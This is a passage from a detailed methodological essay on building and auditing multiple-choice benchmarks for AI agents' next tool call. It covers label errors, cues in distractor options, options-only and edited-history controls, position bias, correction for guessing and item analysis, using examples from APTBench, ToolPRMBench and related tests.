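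The last row is surprising. Kimi K2 answered 126 of the 147 setup-error questions correctly, but only 14 of the 147 were valid according to the audit. At least 112 of its correct answers were therefore on invalid questions, far more than if it had chosen evenly between two good options. One explanation is that the rubric was too strict, and the marked answer was usually the best even when another would have worked. The other is that something else about the marked answer gave it away, so the model could pick it without knowing whether it was right.

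This means a high score is not good evidence of correct labels. Kimi K2 also scored 86.6% on the English research-step questions. If it did so by actually solving them, $w + d/2$ could hardly be more than 13.4%. But the same model scored almost as well on questions that the audit found nearly all invalid.

Label errors can also distort comparisons between models, because they don't always lower every model's score equally. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) corrects faulty scoring scripts and reference answers in a benchmark where agents prepare data for analysis. Before the corrections, the agent SWE-Agent passed 46 of 203 items and the agent ReAct passed 41. Afterwards, both passed 66. These agents produced their own work rather than choosing from options, but a faulty answer key could also create a false gap between models in a multiple-choice test.

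### An order of checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, so that fewer questions need human review or test runs. The two lists below combine the methods above with some additions, and nobody has tested either list as a whole.

**With a verifier:**

1. Compare the options as text, ignoring differences such as the order of arguments, and remove duplicates.
2. Run the verifier on the state before the step, where it should fail, and again after the marked option, where it should pass.
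3. Run every distractor from a fresh copy of the same state. Discard any that passes, and treat a crash as no result.
4. Ask someone who knows the field to read the distractors that failed only a few tests. If a distractor failed because of a requirement that the task never states, discard it.
5. Ask the same person whether the marked option does everything the task requests, including things the tests don't cover.

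**Without a verifier:**

1. Remove duplicates in the same way.
2. Keep only trajectories whose final answer is right and follows from what the agent found.
3. Drop recorded steps whose results nothing later in the trajectory uses.
4. Run the distractors that only read information, such as searches. If one returns the fact the agent needs at that step, discard it. This check would probably catch the biography search.
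5. Show the options, unlabelled and in random order, to models from different companies, excluding the one that wrote the distractors. Ask each to list every acceptable option.
6. Have people settle the questions on which the models disagree with each other or with the label.

In both cases, people should also answer a random sample of the questions that passed every check, without seeing the labels. This is the only step that estimates how many errors remain. If they find no errors in 100 questions, the true error rate is probably below 3%, and if they find none in 300, it is probably below 1%. OpenAI's engineers had to form their own view of each task before reading the automated analysis, which is a good rule here too.

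Once many models have taken the test, their answers can also help find faulty questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* describes a method that assumes a model's average score sums up its ability, and looks for questions whose answers differ widely from the pattern this implies. For example, a question that weak models get right and strong models get wrong would be suspicious. Experts then have to review it, because the strong models may share a mistake, and deleting the question would remove one of the few that could reveal it.

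## Finding cues that give the answer away

Even if every label is right, the options may give the answer away. Such cues are one possible explanation for Kimi K2's high score on setup-error questions, most of which an audit found invalid. Corrupting a correct call tends to create cues because every wrong option starts as a copy of the answer.

### What the options have in common

Suppose a user asks an assistant to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM. The agent has searched the calendar, and the results list the dentist as `evt_482` and a haircut as `evt_517`. A test-maker corrupts the correct call three times and changes a different field each time. (The tools and values are made up. `copy_event` puts a copy at the new time and leaves the original in place.)

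| Option | Tool | Event | New time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `update_event` | `evt_517` | 16:00 |
| B | `copy_event` | `evt_482` | 16:00 |
| C | `update_event` | `evt_482` | 16:00 |
| D | `update_event` | `evt_482` | 14:00 |
| **Most common value** | `update_event` | `evt_482` | 16:00 |

The last row matches option C, the correct call. As with the searches about Gunba, a solver could find it by combining the most common values, without seeing the request. The cue comes from the set of options as a whole. Each distractor is reasonable on its own, with a single error, and only the history shows that `evt_517` is the haircut.

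Picking the option that shares the most fields with the others also finds the answer. Option C shares two fields with each of the other three, six in all. A, B and D each share two with C and one with each of the other two, four in all. In *MMDM*, a benchmark of 5,448 decision questions, Shen, Zong and colleagues (2026) checked whether resemblance among options written in the database language SQL was enough to find the answer without the question.

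The cue can only occur with at least three options. With a single distractor, each value of a changed field appears once, so paired tests such as ToolPRMBench don't have this problem. The cue also disappears if all the distractors change the same field to different values, for example by naming three other events, because each event then appears once.

Qin and colleagues' error list creates a related cue in their research questions. Mismatched and malformed distractors keep the correct plan and corrupt only the call. If a question has one of each, the correct plan appears in three of the six options, while each of the other plans may appear only once. A solver can pick the repeated plan, then discard the call that breaks the tool's specification and the call that contradicts its plan, which leaves only the correct option. How often this works depends on which errors the generator chose, and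 nobody appears to have measured it.

### A crossed design

The balanced set suggested earlier for search queries also works for whole calls. Here it combines two tools with two events, which removes the majority cue:

| | `evt_482` (dentist) | `evt_517` (haircut) |
|---|---|---|
| **`update_event`** | Correct | Wrong event |
| **`copy_event`** | Wrong tool | Wrong tool and event |

All four calls have the time 16:00, and each tool and each event appears twice, so the correct call has as much in common with the others as each wrong call does. The solver has to read the request to reject `copy_event` and the search results to reject `evt_517`.

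This design has drawbacks. It no longer includes a wrong time, so the question covers only two fields. It also requires both tools to accept the same arguments, so a web search can't be crossed with a call that ends the task.

Partial knowledge also earns more. Suppose a solver knows the right tool with probability $p$ and the right event with probability $q$, independently, and guesses whatever it doesn't know. Its expected score is

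$$\frac{1+p}{2} \cdot \frac{1+q}{2}.$$

On crossed questions, a solver that always gets the tool right but has to guess the event scores 50%. In the first table, the same knowledge would eliminate only option B and raise the score from 25% to 33%, provided the solver overlooked the majority cue. A score of 50% on crossed questions could therefore come from a solver that reads requests perfectly and ignores histories. Reporting how often the chosen option names the right event, which would be 50% by chance, addresses this problem.

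Four options can even balance three fields, if each distractor changes two of them:

- `update_event`, `evt_482`, 16:00 (correct)
- `update_event`, `evt_517`, 14:00
- `copy_event`, `evt_482`, 14:00
- `copy_event`, `evt_517`, 16:00

Every value appears twice. But each distractor has two errors, and a solver can reject it by noticing either one, so a right answer shows less about which errors the solver noticed.

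Another way to avoid these cues is to use every action available to the agent as an option, so that nobody has to write distractors. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) does this with a program that lists the actions from the environment or database. If there would be more than 255, the model being tested chooses the tool and each argument separately and gets credit only if the whole call is right. No language model proposes options during the test, because the result would then partly measure that model. This method works for calendars and bookings, where a program can list every event or flight, but not for web searches, because nobody can list every possible query.

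### Length, wording, names and stops

Length can also point to the answer, because adding an argument makes a call longer and removing one makes it shorter. With four options, the correct one should be the longest, second longest, third longest and shortest equally often, so that always picking the longest scores 25%. Equal average lengths are not enough, because the correct option could still always be second longest.

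Wording is harder to control. Xu and Gao's classifier detected injected errors from ordinary words such as "already" and "now", which no list of banned phrases would include. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models respect individual users' preferences, checks for such cues in two ways. It trains a classifier on style alone to separate the preferred responses from the rejected ones. It also paraphrases the responses and tests whether the reward models still prefer the same ones, which they did. With tool calls, a test-maker can safely paraphrase only the plan, because rewording an argument may change what the call does.

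A corrupted tool may have a name that marks it as a copy. In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) altered real tools to make tempting wrong ones. Their wrong tools include `advanced_convert_units`, `news_search_2023` and `get_forecast_mumbai`, alongside the real `convert_units`, `news_search` and `get_forecast`. A solver could avoid all three by choosing the plainest name. These distractors are tools rather than calls, but a distractor call that uses an invented tool has the same weakness. Borrowing tools that are the right answer elsewhere in the test is safer.

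Stopping is a cue because it is so often wrong. In a trajectory of $n$ steps, only the last step should end the task. If the test also offers stopping as a distractor at every earlier step, stopping is right in only one of the $n$ questions. When questions have $k$ options, a type of action gives nothing away only if it is right in $1/k$ of the questions that offer it.

When a question has six options, as in APTBench's research questions, stopping should be wrong five times for every time it is right. A 20-step trajectory that offers an early stop at every opportunity has 19 wrong stops and one right one, so a solver that never stops would miss one question and eliminate an option in the other 19. The test-maker could instead offer an early stop at only five of those 19 steps, preferably late ones, since otherwise a solver could infer from a long history that stopping is right. Short trajectories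 have too few wrong stops. In the three-step Abkhazia example, stopping would be right in one of the three questions that offer it, which is twice the chance level.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026), which tests whether agents answer from evidence they were allowed to use, balances questions in a similar way. For questions about whether a person could have known a fact at a certain time, it balances cases where the answer is yes, cases where the person lacked permission, and cases where the evidence didn't exist yet. The language model that words the questions never receives the answer. A distractor generator can't work that way, because it needs the correct call to corrupt, but a second model could put all the plans into one style without being told which is correct.

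### How much options can reveal

The best measurements of these cues come from question answering, not from tool calls. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to choose the right answer from the options without seeing the question. They trained it on a benchmark's training questions if it had any, and otherwise on half of the test questions, measuring accuracy on the other half.

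| Benchmark | Chance level | Accuracy without the question | Adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

The last column is $(a - c)/(1 - c)$, where $a$ is the accuracy and $c$ the chance level. It is the share of questions the model would have to solve to reach that accuracy if it guessed on the rest.

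MMLU consists largely of questions from human exams. For its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options to bring the number from four to ten. This lowered the accuracy expected from random guessing from 25% to 10%, yet the model's accuracy without the question rose slightly. The obvious explanation is that the added options were easy to recognize as additions, although the two benchmarks also differ in their questions. SuperGPQA, whose makers also had help from language models, shows a similar gap between accuracy without the question and chance. On MMMU-Pro, which asks about images, the model reached 51% without the image or the question.

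When Chandak and colleagues just prompted the same model with MMLU-Pro's options, it scored 23%, compared with 41% after training. A test-maker who only prompts a model can therefore miss more than half of what the options reveal.

Model-written distractors don't necessarily make a test easier. *D-GEN* (Byun and Choi, 2025) replaced MMLU's wrong options with ones from a model trained to write distractors. The 21 tested models scored about five points lower on average, and their ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.99). However, the tested models could see the questions, and similar rankings don't rule out cues, since stronger models may also be better at using them.

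### Filtering out the easy options

Attempts to remove such cues automatically go back at least to SWAG (2018) and HellaSwag (2019), tests in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a short description. Both papers used a language model to generate many wrong endings and trained a classifier to distinguish them from the real ones. They then replaced the wrong endings the classifier identified and repeated the process, a method called adversarial filtering.

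Filtering removes only the cues that the chosen classifier can find. HellaSwag was filtered this way, yet a 4-billion-parameter model could later be trained to answer 87% of it from the endings alone. GoldenSwag is a corrected subset of HellaSwag. Without the question, prompted models do worse on it than on the original, but a model trained on the options does better, reaching 93%. The correction removed the cues that prompted models use but left others.

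A corrupted tool call that no classifier can distinguish from the correct call may also be correct, like the search for Gunba's biography. Repeated filtering would favor such calls, so the test-maker has to check the labels again after every round.

### Guessing the question from the options

A solver that isn't shown the question may still score high by inferring the question and then answering it. This takes some of the knowledge the test is supposed to measure, so a high score without the question doesn't always mean the test is faulty.

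The best evidence for this view comes from the reasoning that models write when they see only the options. Balepur and colleagues found that when models answered grade-school science questions correctly, they had usually reconstructed the question correctly. The same pattern held for MMLU's college subjects, where the reconstruction matched the real question for 77% of right answers and 13% of wrong ones. Shallow tricks were associated with wrong answers. Longer reasoning improved GPT-5 Mini's score only slightly, so it didn't seem to uncover many new shortcuts.

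There is also evidence against it. *Artifacts or Abduction*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that models could sometimes infer the question, but that this ability could not fully explain their scores. Chandak and colleagues got above-chance results even from small embedding models, which turn text into numbers and write no reasoning. Such models are unlikely to be reconstructing the question. Chandak and colleagues also accept that a model may ignore a shortcut when it is given the question.

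These findings are compatible because large models that reason may often infer the question, while a small trained model finds statistical differences between right and wrong options. Either way, the score measures what the options reveal, which may not be what a solver relied on when it saw the full problem.

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, try to separate fair inference from shortcuts. Their toolkit works as follows:

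1. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer from the options alone, reasoning step by step, and guess the missing question.
2. The toolkit takes a majority vote of the three.
3. A language model judges whether the guessed question means the same as the real one.
4. The toolkit reports a shortcut if the models found the right answer but guessed the wrong question.

On 271 questions that people had also labelled, GPT-5 as the judge agreed with them 82% of the time. A judge that called every question free of shortcuts would have agreed 64% of the time. The toolkit also showed that some of the options MMLU-Pro added to make guessing harder were implausible or also correct.

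**The defense of options-only success is much weaker for tool calls.** A solver that reconstructs a science question from its options still needs to know the science. But a next-step question is supposed to test whether the solver can follow a history, and a solver that reconstructs the history from the options doesn't have to follow it. The last step of this procedure would therefore be the wrong filter for such a test. It would excuse a question because the models had correctly guessed the history, which the options should not reveal.

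In the crossed calendar example, such a reconstruction is impossible. Nothing in the four calls indicates which identifier belongs to the dentist.

### Options-only checks on agent tests

The closest published result for agents is in *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In its benchmark, a model sees the history of a coding or research task and two directions the agent could take next, one of which led to a better outcome. The options are short descriptions of an approach, not tool calls. Some come from two attempts at the same task that went different ways, and others from a single run in which the agent abandoned one approach for another. None were made by corrupting a correct action.

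Pan and colleagues prompted the generator to write both options in the same tone, length range and level of detail, and to reject any case where one was a strawman. They then showed four other models only the two options and discarded any question that all four answered correctly. This filter removed 60% of the questions, leaving 729 of 1,809.

One discarded question could be answered without the history. It was about building a program that uses GPT-3.5 to solve coding problems. The first option was to return stored answers for three problems and nothing for the rest, and the second was to keep a general method for all of them.

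Much of the 60% removed could come from preferences the four models share rather than from real cues. If the models guessed independently, they would all be right about 6% of the time. If they had identical preferences unrelated to the answer, they would always agree, so they would all be right half the time.

A filter like this can also leave a new cue. It discards questions where the models' shared preference points to the right answer and keeps those where it points to the wrong one, so choosing the less attractive option could be a good strategy. One hint of this is that an untrained Qwen3.6-27B averaged 42.7% on the 390 engineering questions, where random guessing would average 50%, although unusable answers may also have lowered its score. Training on other questions from the benchmark raised it to 62.4%. Part of that gain could come from learning to avoid the more attractive option,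 and testing the trained model on the options alone would show how much.

It would be safer to stop discarding correctly guessed questions once the options-only score falls to chance. Discarding more leaves the cue in place but makes it predict wrong options.

Shen and colleagues also hid everything except the options and removed questions whose answers models could guess from names or descriptions. Their benchmark includes 239 questions drawn from agents' histories. These ask which tool or skill to use next, so the options are tools with descriptions instead of complete calls.

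Nobody appears to have published an options-only score for questions whose distractors are corrupted tool calls. The figures from question answering show that the effect can be large, but we can't use them to work out its size in a test like APTBench, so each test-maker has to measure it.

### Four controls

Four controls can locate the problem. The first three withhold information, and the last changes it.

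| Control | What a high score shows | What a low score could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | The options reveal the answer | There are no cues, or this solver missed them |
| Options and task, no history | The request and general knowledge are enough | The question needs the history, or the solver is weak |
| Simple classifier on surface features | A nameable cue works across many questions | Any remaining cues lie outside the chosen features |
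| Edited history | The solver's choice follows the history | The solver relied on the options or memory, or misread the history |

The options-only control works best with both a prompted strong model and a trained small one, since they find different cues. All the questions from one trajectory should go into the same half of the data, or the small model may memorize names and answers from neighboring steps. The number of questions limits what this control can detect. With 500 four-option questions, guessing will usually score between 21% and 29%, so a result of 28% is no evidence of a cue.

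*EMBER-Bench* (2026) tests memory in long tasks for agents that act in physical surroundings. As a control, the model answers 548 next-action questions from the task, the current image and four options, without video of what happened before. An equivalent control for tool calls would give the model the task, the options and the latest tool result, but nothing from earlier steps. Running it with and without that result would separate questions that depend on the last step from those that depend on earlier ones.

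The score should be compared with what the design predicts, which isn't always the chance level. In the crossed example, a solver that sees only the request can identify the correct tool but not the correct event, so it should score about 50%. A score of 80% would mean that something else gives away the event.

**A simple classifier.** The easiest version is a set of one-line rules, each scored over the whole test:

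- Pick the longest option.
- Pick the option that has the most in common with the others.
- Pick a plan that appears more than once.
- Never stop.
- Pick the tool with the plainest name.

If a rule picks the correct option more often than chance, the cue it uses needs fixing. A classifier can then combine several cues, and its weights show which ones matter. A trained language model may detect more cues, but its score alone doesn't show which ones it used.

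Editing the history is the most direct test of whether the solver uses it. In the calendar example, the test-maker swaps the two identifiers in the search results, so that `evt_517` is now the dentist event. The options and their order stay the same, but the correct option is now `update_event` with `evt_517`, which used to be a distractor.

As with the two cuts of the Abkhazia trajectory, a solver that ignores the history gets the same input for both versions of a pair, so its probabilities of picking the two correct answers, $p$ and $q$, add up to at most 1. Its chance of getting both versions right on separate attempts is $pq$, which is at most 1/4. If a solver gets both versions right in more than 25% of pairs, and the excess is larger than sampling error, the options alone can't explain the result. A solver that ignores the history and always gives the same answer to the same input would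 get no pairs right.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses this method for ordinary questions. A language model minimally edits the question so that a neighboring option becomes the only correct one, while the options stay the same. Shen and colleagues describe a related benchmark, DecideBench, with 400 decisions that test whether models respond when a change in the context changes the answer. Its longest input is 229 tokens, so it can't test whether models respond to such a change deep in an agent's history.

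Edits work best on private or invented data. If a test-maker changed the Abkhazia results to show that Ardzinba won, a model that had learned the real result in training might reasonably treat the edited results as wrong. The test-maker must also change every later mention of the fact, including those in the agent's own plans, or the history will contradict itself. A program can swap two identifiers reliably, but if a language model rewrites the history, someone needs to check the new labels.

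Passing this control still doesn't require much reasoning. A solver could find the word "dentist" in the results and copy the identifier beside it.

### Softening a suspected cue

A test-maker who suspects a cue can weaken it and run the test again. Anand and Chattaraj did this with their corrupted tools. Agents carried out 120 tasks with these tools mixed with real ones, and some of the descriptions contained giveaway phrases. The tools with exaggerated powers, for example, promised "research-grade accuracy". A model might have avoided them by spotting the phrase, without considering what the task needed.

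Anand and Chattaraj softened the wording in three of their six types of corrupted tool. They replaced a promise of research-grade accuracy with "optimized variant with extended precision", for example. They kept the tasks, tool names and arguments unchanged and ran all eight models another 2,880 times in total. If the strong models had been using the original phrases to spot corrupted tools, they should have chosen those tools more often after the change. The average share of their calls that went to corrupted tools barely changed, going from 7.9% to 7.5%. Anand and Chattaraj conclude that these models were reasoning about the tools.

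The result counts against simple phrase-spotting, but it has two gaps. First, as they acknowledge, the exaggerated description could tempt a model to choose the tool as well as warn it that the tool was fake. GPT-4.1 chose an exaggerated tool in 57.9% of the relevant tasks before the descriptions were softened and 49.2% afterward, presumably because the softer wording was less tempting. If softening also made the fakes harder to recognize, the two effects could cancel out. Second, the tool names stayed the same, so a model could still have avoided `advanced_convert_units` because of its prefix.

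Another of Anand and Chattaraj's results may involve the majority cue. When they added all six types of corrupted tool to every task, instead of only the types chosen for that task, five of the six commercial models used the corrupted tools less. They suggest that the models read the descriptions more carefully. But if a task includes several corrupted copies of the same tool, a model could also identify the original from what the copies have in common. Repeating both conditions with unrelated names for the corrupted tools would help to separate these explanations.

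## Scoring the test and measuring how hard each option is

A model's score on the same questions depends on how the tester reads its answers and on the order of the options. A single overall score also doesn't show which distractors the model chose.

### Reading the answer

With a base model, the tester usually needs only one letter. Qin and colleagues, whose prompts end in an open bracket, take whichever token the model finds most probable. Yu and colleagues look up the probability of each option letter and take the highest:

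$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} p(\ell \mid u)$$

Here $u$ is the whole prompt, including the history and all four options. This records an answer even if the model's most probable next token is a line break.

The tester can also ignore letters and score each option separately by the probability the model assigns to its text, adjusted for length. This worked badly on Patch MCQ. On the DeepSWE questions, where chance is 25%, the ten base models averaged 26.9% this way and 38.6% when Yu and colleagues scored the letters, probably because working and failing edits can be almost identical. A correct call and its corrupted copy can be just as similar, so letters are the safer choice for tests made by degradation. The exception was Nemotron-3-Nano, the weakest model, which did slightly better without letters on one of the two question sets, since a model benefits from seeing the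 options together only if it can compare them.

Models trained to follow instructions can write out their reasoning before they choose. Li and colleagues ask for a short reason followed by "Action1" or "Action2", which a program then extracts. Some replies will be cut off or badly formatted. If 10% of the replies to two-option questions are unusable and the model guesses on the rest, it scores 45%, which looks worse than guessing, so testers should report the number of unusable replies separately.

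A tester can combine the two methods by letting the model reason and then reading the letter probabilities. Yu and colleagues got near-chance accuracy when they used the probabilities from before the reasoning instead.

### Position bias

Many models favor a particular letter or position, regardless of the option's content. Qin and colleagues shuffle the options, so a model that always picks B gets about one question in six right. Yu and colleagues go further and put the correct option under each letter exactly 189 times in their 756 DeepSWE questions.

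Shuffling stops a bias from raising the average score, but the bias can still cost a model points on questions it could otherwise answer. Yu and colleagues therefore ask each question four times, moving the options along one place each time, and average the probabilities for each option. If $\ell_r(o)$ is the letter of option $o$ in order $r$, the average is

$$\bar{p}(o) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r=0}^{3} p(\ell_r(o) \mid u_r).$$

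The made-up example below has a model that slightly prefers the correct option but strongly prefers the letter A.

| Option listed under A | Correct | Wrong 1 | Wrong 2 | Wrong 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 1 | 0.33 | **0.44** | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Correct | **0.60** | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wrong 2 | **0.38** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Wrong 3 | **0.38** | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| **Average** | **0.42** | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

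The model would have been marked wrong if only the first order had been used. All four orders are needed because an incomplete set leaves some of the bias in place. Yu and colleagues leave a question unscored if any of its four readings fails. This is sensible, but different models may be scored on different questions, so comparisons should use the questions that every model completed.

On the DeepSWE questions, averaging over four option orders raised the mean score from 37.2% to 41.1%. Individual models ranged from losing 0.5 points to gaining 8.1, and the top two swapped places. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base led Hy3-Preview-Base by 45.6% to 42.7% in a single order but trailed by 50.3% to 50.8% after averaging, a gap well within sampling error on 756 questions. Position bias may not explain the whole gain, because the models reasoned before answering and four orders also gave them four attempts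 at the reasoning. Asking each question four times in the same order would show how much the extra attempts helped.

In TRBench-BFCL, Li, Tu and colleagues give credit only for a right choice in both orders. This stricter rule penalizes position bias instead of averaging it out, and it means that there is no single chance level:

| How a judge with no knowledge chooses | Expected score |
|---|---|
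| Always picks the first option | 0% |
| Guesses separately each time | 25% |
| Has a fixed preference unrelated to which option is right | 50% |

Some reward models score each option separately, so order can't affect them. If their scores are unrelated to which option is correct, they belong in the last row. A judge that writes its answer could belong in any of the three rows. It would help to report how often each judge was right in both orders, wrong in both, or changed its choice when the order changed.

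### Correcting for guessing

The adjustment for guessing applied earlier to options-only scores also works for ordinary scores. For a score of $p$ on questions with $k$ options, the share of answers the solver needs to know is

$$s = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

The correction leaves the ranking of models unchanged when every question has the same number of options. It is useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options and for checking how much a score depends on easy distractors.

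On APTBench's English research-step questions, which have six options, Qwen3-1.7B scored 53.09% and Kimi K2 scored 86.64%. The first row below uses all six options. The other rows assume the solver can reject some distractors without reading the history, for example because the calls are malformed.

| Distractors rejected at once | Options left | Qwen3-1.7B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 43.7% | 84.0% |
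| 1 | 5 | 41.4% | 83.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 37.5% | 82.2% |
| 3 | 3 | 29.6% | 80.0% |
| 4 | 2 | 6.2% | 73.3% |

If a format check eliminates three distractors, Qwen3-1.7B needs to know the answer to only about 30% of the questions, instead of 44%. Kimi K2's figure hardly moves. **Easy distractors therefore inflate the scores of weak models most, which makes the gap between weak and strong models look smaller than it is.**

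Most steps probably have fewer than three options that can be rejected on format, since the generator had six error types to choose from when the correct step was a search. Three is more plausible for final steps, where the generator had only three error types for five wrong options. Qwen3-1.7B scored 36.5% on the 417 Chinese questions, close to the 33.3% expected from rejecting three options and guessing among the others. But a model that rejected nothing on format, knew 24% of the answers and guessed the rest would get about the same score, so this is only weak evidence that Qwen3-1.7B rejected three options.

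On 614 questions, the 95% margin of error around 53.09% is about 3.9 points. The correction widens it to 4.7 points for six options and 5.9 for three. The true margins are probably wider, because questions from the same trajectory aren't independent.

The correction can also change a comparison between solvers with different chance levels. On TRBench-BFCL's multi-turn questions, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which scores each option separately, got 59.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 got 41.0%. With chance levels of 50% and 25%, their corrected scores are 19.6% and 21.3%, so Skywork's apparent lead of almost 19 points disappears. The 25% chance level assumes that Claude guesses separately in each order when it doesn't know the answer, which nobody seems to have checked.

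### Which distractors do any work

Exam designers use item analysis to see how often test-takers choose each wrong option, or distractor. A useful distractor attracts weaker test-takers more than stronger ones. A common rule of thumb is that a distractor is ineffective if fewer than 5% of test-takers choose it. If stronger test-takers choose a distractor more often than weaker ones, someone should check whether it is really wrong.

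The figures below are invented to show how the results might look when each question has one distractor of every type listed.

| Option | Chosen by weaker models | Chosen by stronger models | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 44% | 76% | |
| Stopping too early | 25% | 5% | Works well |
| Needless search | 18% | 6% | Works well |
| Irrelevant page | 7% | 1% | Works for weaker models |
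| Moving on too early | 5% | 12% | Check the labels |
| Malformed call | 1% | 0% | Does no work |

These questions have six options, but the malformed call adds practically no difficulty, so the correction for guessing should use five options, or fewer for the stronger models.

Exams may have thousands of test-takers, whereas Qin and colleagues tested 14 models and Yu and colleagues tested 10. With 14 models, one model changing its answer moves a distractor's selection rate by 7 percentage points, so rates for a single question are unreliable. Pooling all the distractors of one error type gives steadier figures. Averaging each option's probability across the rotated orders also helps, because it shows how close each model came to choosing every option, including the ones it rejected.

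How often models pick a distractor also depends on the other wrong options. Few models may pick a needless search when a very tempting early stop is also offered, but many may pick it when it is the only wrong option. To compare error types fairly, a tester can present each distractor alone with the correct call, which takes five two-option questions instead of one six-option question.

Published results rarely allow this kind of analysis. When2Call is an exception because it asks for a choice between kinds of behavior and counts each kind of wrong choice. Li and colleagues show how common each error type is in ToolPRMBench but report accuracy only by source benchmark. Li, Tu and colleagues count 20 error types in TRBench-BFCL but report accuracy by kind of task.

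The results by task suggest that the distractor matters more than the complexity of the request. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 81.0% on requests that needed one simple call and 91.4% on requests that needed several calls at once. GPT-4o scored 69.3% and 86.7%. The requests that needed several calls were easier to judge, perhaps because their wrong answers often had a call missing, which a judge can notice by counting. A breakdown by error type would test this explanation.

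### Random and plausible distractors

The best direct comparison of easy and hard distractors comes from ordinary benchmarks rather than agent tests. *From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025) turned tests that require a written answer into multiple-choice tests, to track a model's progress efficiently during training. Some of these tests had both a set of random distractors, taken from the answers to other questions, and a set of "smart" distractors, which were plausible wrong answers.

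One question asks which European country was the first to abolish capital punishment, and the marked answer is Norway. The random distractors are "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6". The smart ones, written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, are Germany, Italy and Poland. A solver can reject all the random distractors by knowing the answer must be a country.

The random version followed progress about as well as the smart one. Hangya and colleagues measured how closely each multiple-choice score tracked the written-answer score during training, using eight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. On trivia, the average correlation was 0.87 with smart distractors and 0.86 with random ones. The programming tasks were the closest of their tests to a corrupted tool call, because the smart distractor was a slightly altered, faulty version of a program. There, the average correlation was 0.86 for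 both.

The average doesn't show that random distractors worked better for the smaller models, while smart distractors worked slightly better for the larger ones. Hangya and colleagues suggest this is because weak models often give completely unrelated answers, while better models make small mistakes. This explanation seems reasonable, but only three of the eight models were in the smaller group.

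The choice of options can also affect how early a test shows improvement. On school mathematics problems, models soon learned to pick the right worked solution from several, and their scores leveled off well before their ability to write a solution rose sharply. When the options were final numbers, with the wrong ones taken from models' mistakes, the multiple-choice score also rose late. Hangya and colleagues conclude that the worked-solution test may have needed harder wrong options.

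These figures show how closely scores correlate, but not how much each kind of distractor lowers them. The experiment also scored the text of each option separately, the method that failed on Patch MCQ. Still, the result is a reason to keep some easy distractors in a test meant for very small models. A call copied from an unrelated task may show whether such a model follows the topic at all. Calls of this kind should have their own score, since a stronger model will always reject them.

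### When strong models score below chance

On the BFCL questions in ToolPRMBench, three strong models scored below 50% and a small trained model did far better. Scores like these can be hard to interpret without item analysis.

The number of questions matters here. Li and colleagues list 354 BFCL questions, of which 243 were for training and 111 for testing. For a model that guesses on 111 two-option questions, the standard error is

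$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{111}} \approx 4.7 \text{ points},$$

so guessing will usually score between about 41% and 59%.

| Model | Trained on BFCL questions | Score | Distance from 50%, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 44.1% | 1.2 below |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 45.9% | 0.9 below |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 40.8% | 1.9 below |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 30.1% | 4.2 below |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | Yes | 47.7% | 0.5 below |
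| Qwen3-4B, supervised training with reasoning | Yes | 57.7% | 1.6 above |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | Yes | 86.4% | 7.7 above |

Taken individually, none of the three strong models did clearly worse than guessing. But chance can't explain the untrained Qwen3-4B's score or the 40-point gap between Claude and the best trained model. Thirteen of the 14 models not trained on these questions scored below 50%, which also suggests a common cause.

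Even the count of 111 is uncertain, because no whole number of right answers out of 111 gives 40.8%. Some models may have been scored on a different set. If all 354 questions were used, the standard error would be 2.7 points and Gemini's score would be clearly below chance.

As suggested earlier, strong models may share a misunderstanding that training on the same tools corrects. Other explanations are also possible:

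- **Wrong labels.** If GPT-5 always chose the better action, 56% of the labels would have to be wrong for it to score 44.1%. The errors would also have to follow a pattern, or no model could learn to match 86.4% of the labels.
- **A cue in the options.** Reinforcement learning rewards whatever predicts the label, including any difference in style between the annotator's corrections and the original mistakes. If there is such a cue, supervised training on the same questions didn't teach the model to use it reliably.
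- **The test procedure.** The general models and the trained ones received different prompts. Li and colleagues shuffled the two actions in training but don't say how they ordered them in the test. Unusable replies could also have lowered some scores. Any such problem would have to affect mainly the BFCL questions, since the three strong models did well on those from GTA.

More than one of these explanations may be true. Publishing each model's answer to every question would narrow them down. People who haven't seen the labels could then check the questions on which all three strong models chose the same distractor. Running the trained model on the options alone would test for a cue. Repeating the questions in both orders, and counting unusable replies separately, would test the procedure.

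## Whether scores predict how an agent performs

A company choosing a base model to train as an agent wants a test that predicts which models will do well after training, and it may not care why the test works. Developers therefore often defend these tests by showing that base models' scores correlate with the trained versions' performance on real agent tasks. The correlation can be high even when the questions have serious faults, so a test can help a company choose a model without measuring whether the model reasons about its situation.

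### The original claim for APTBench

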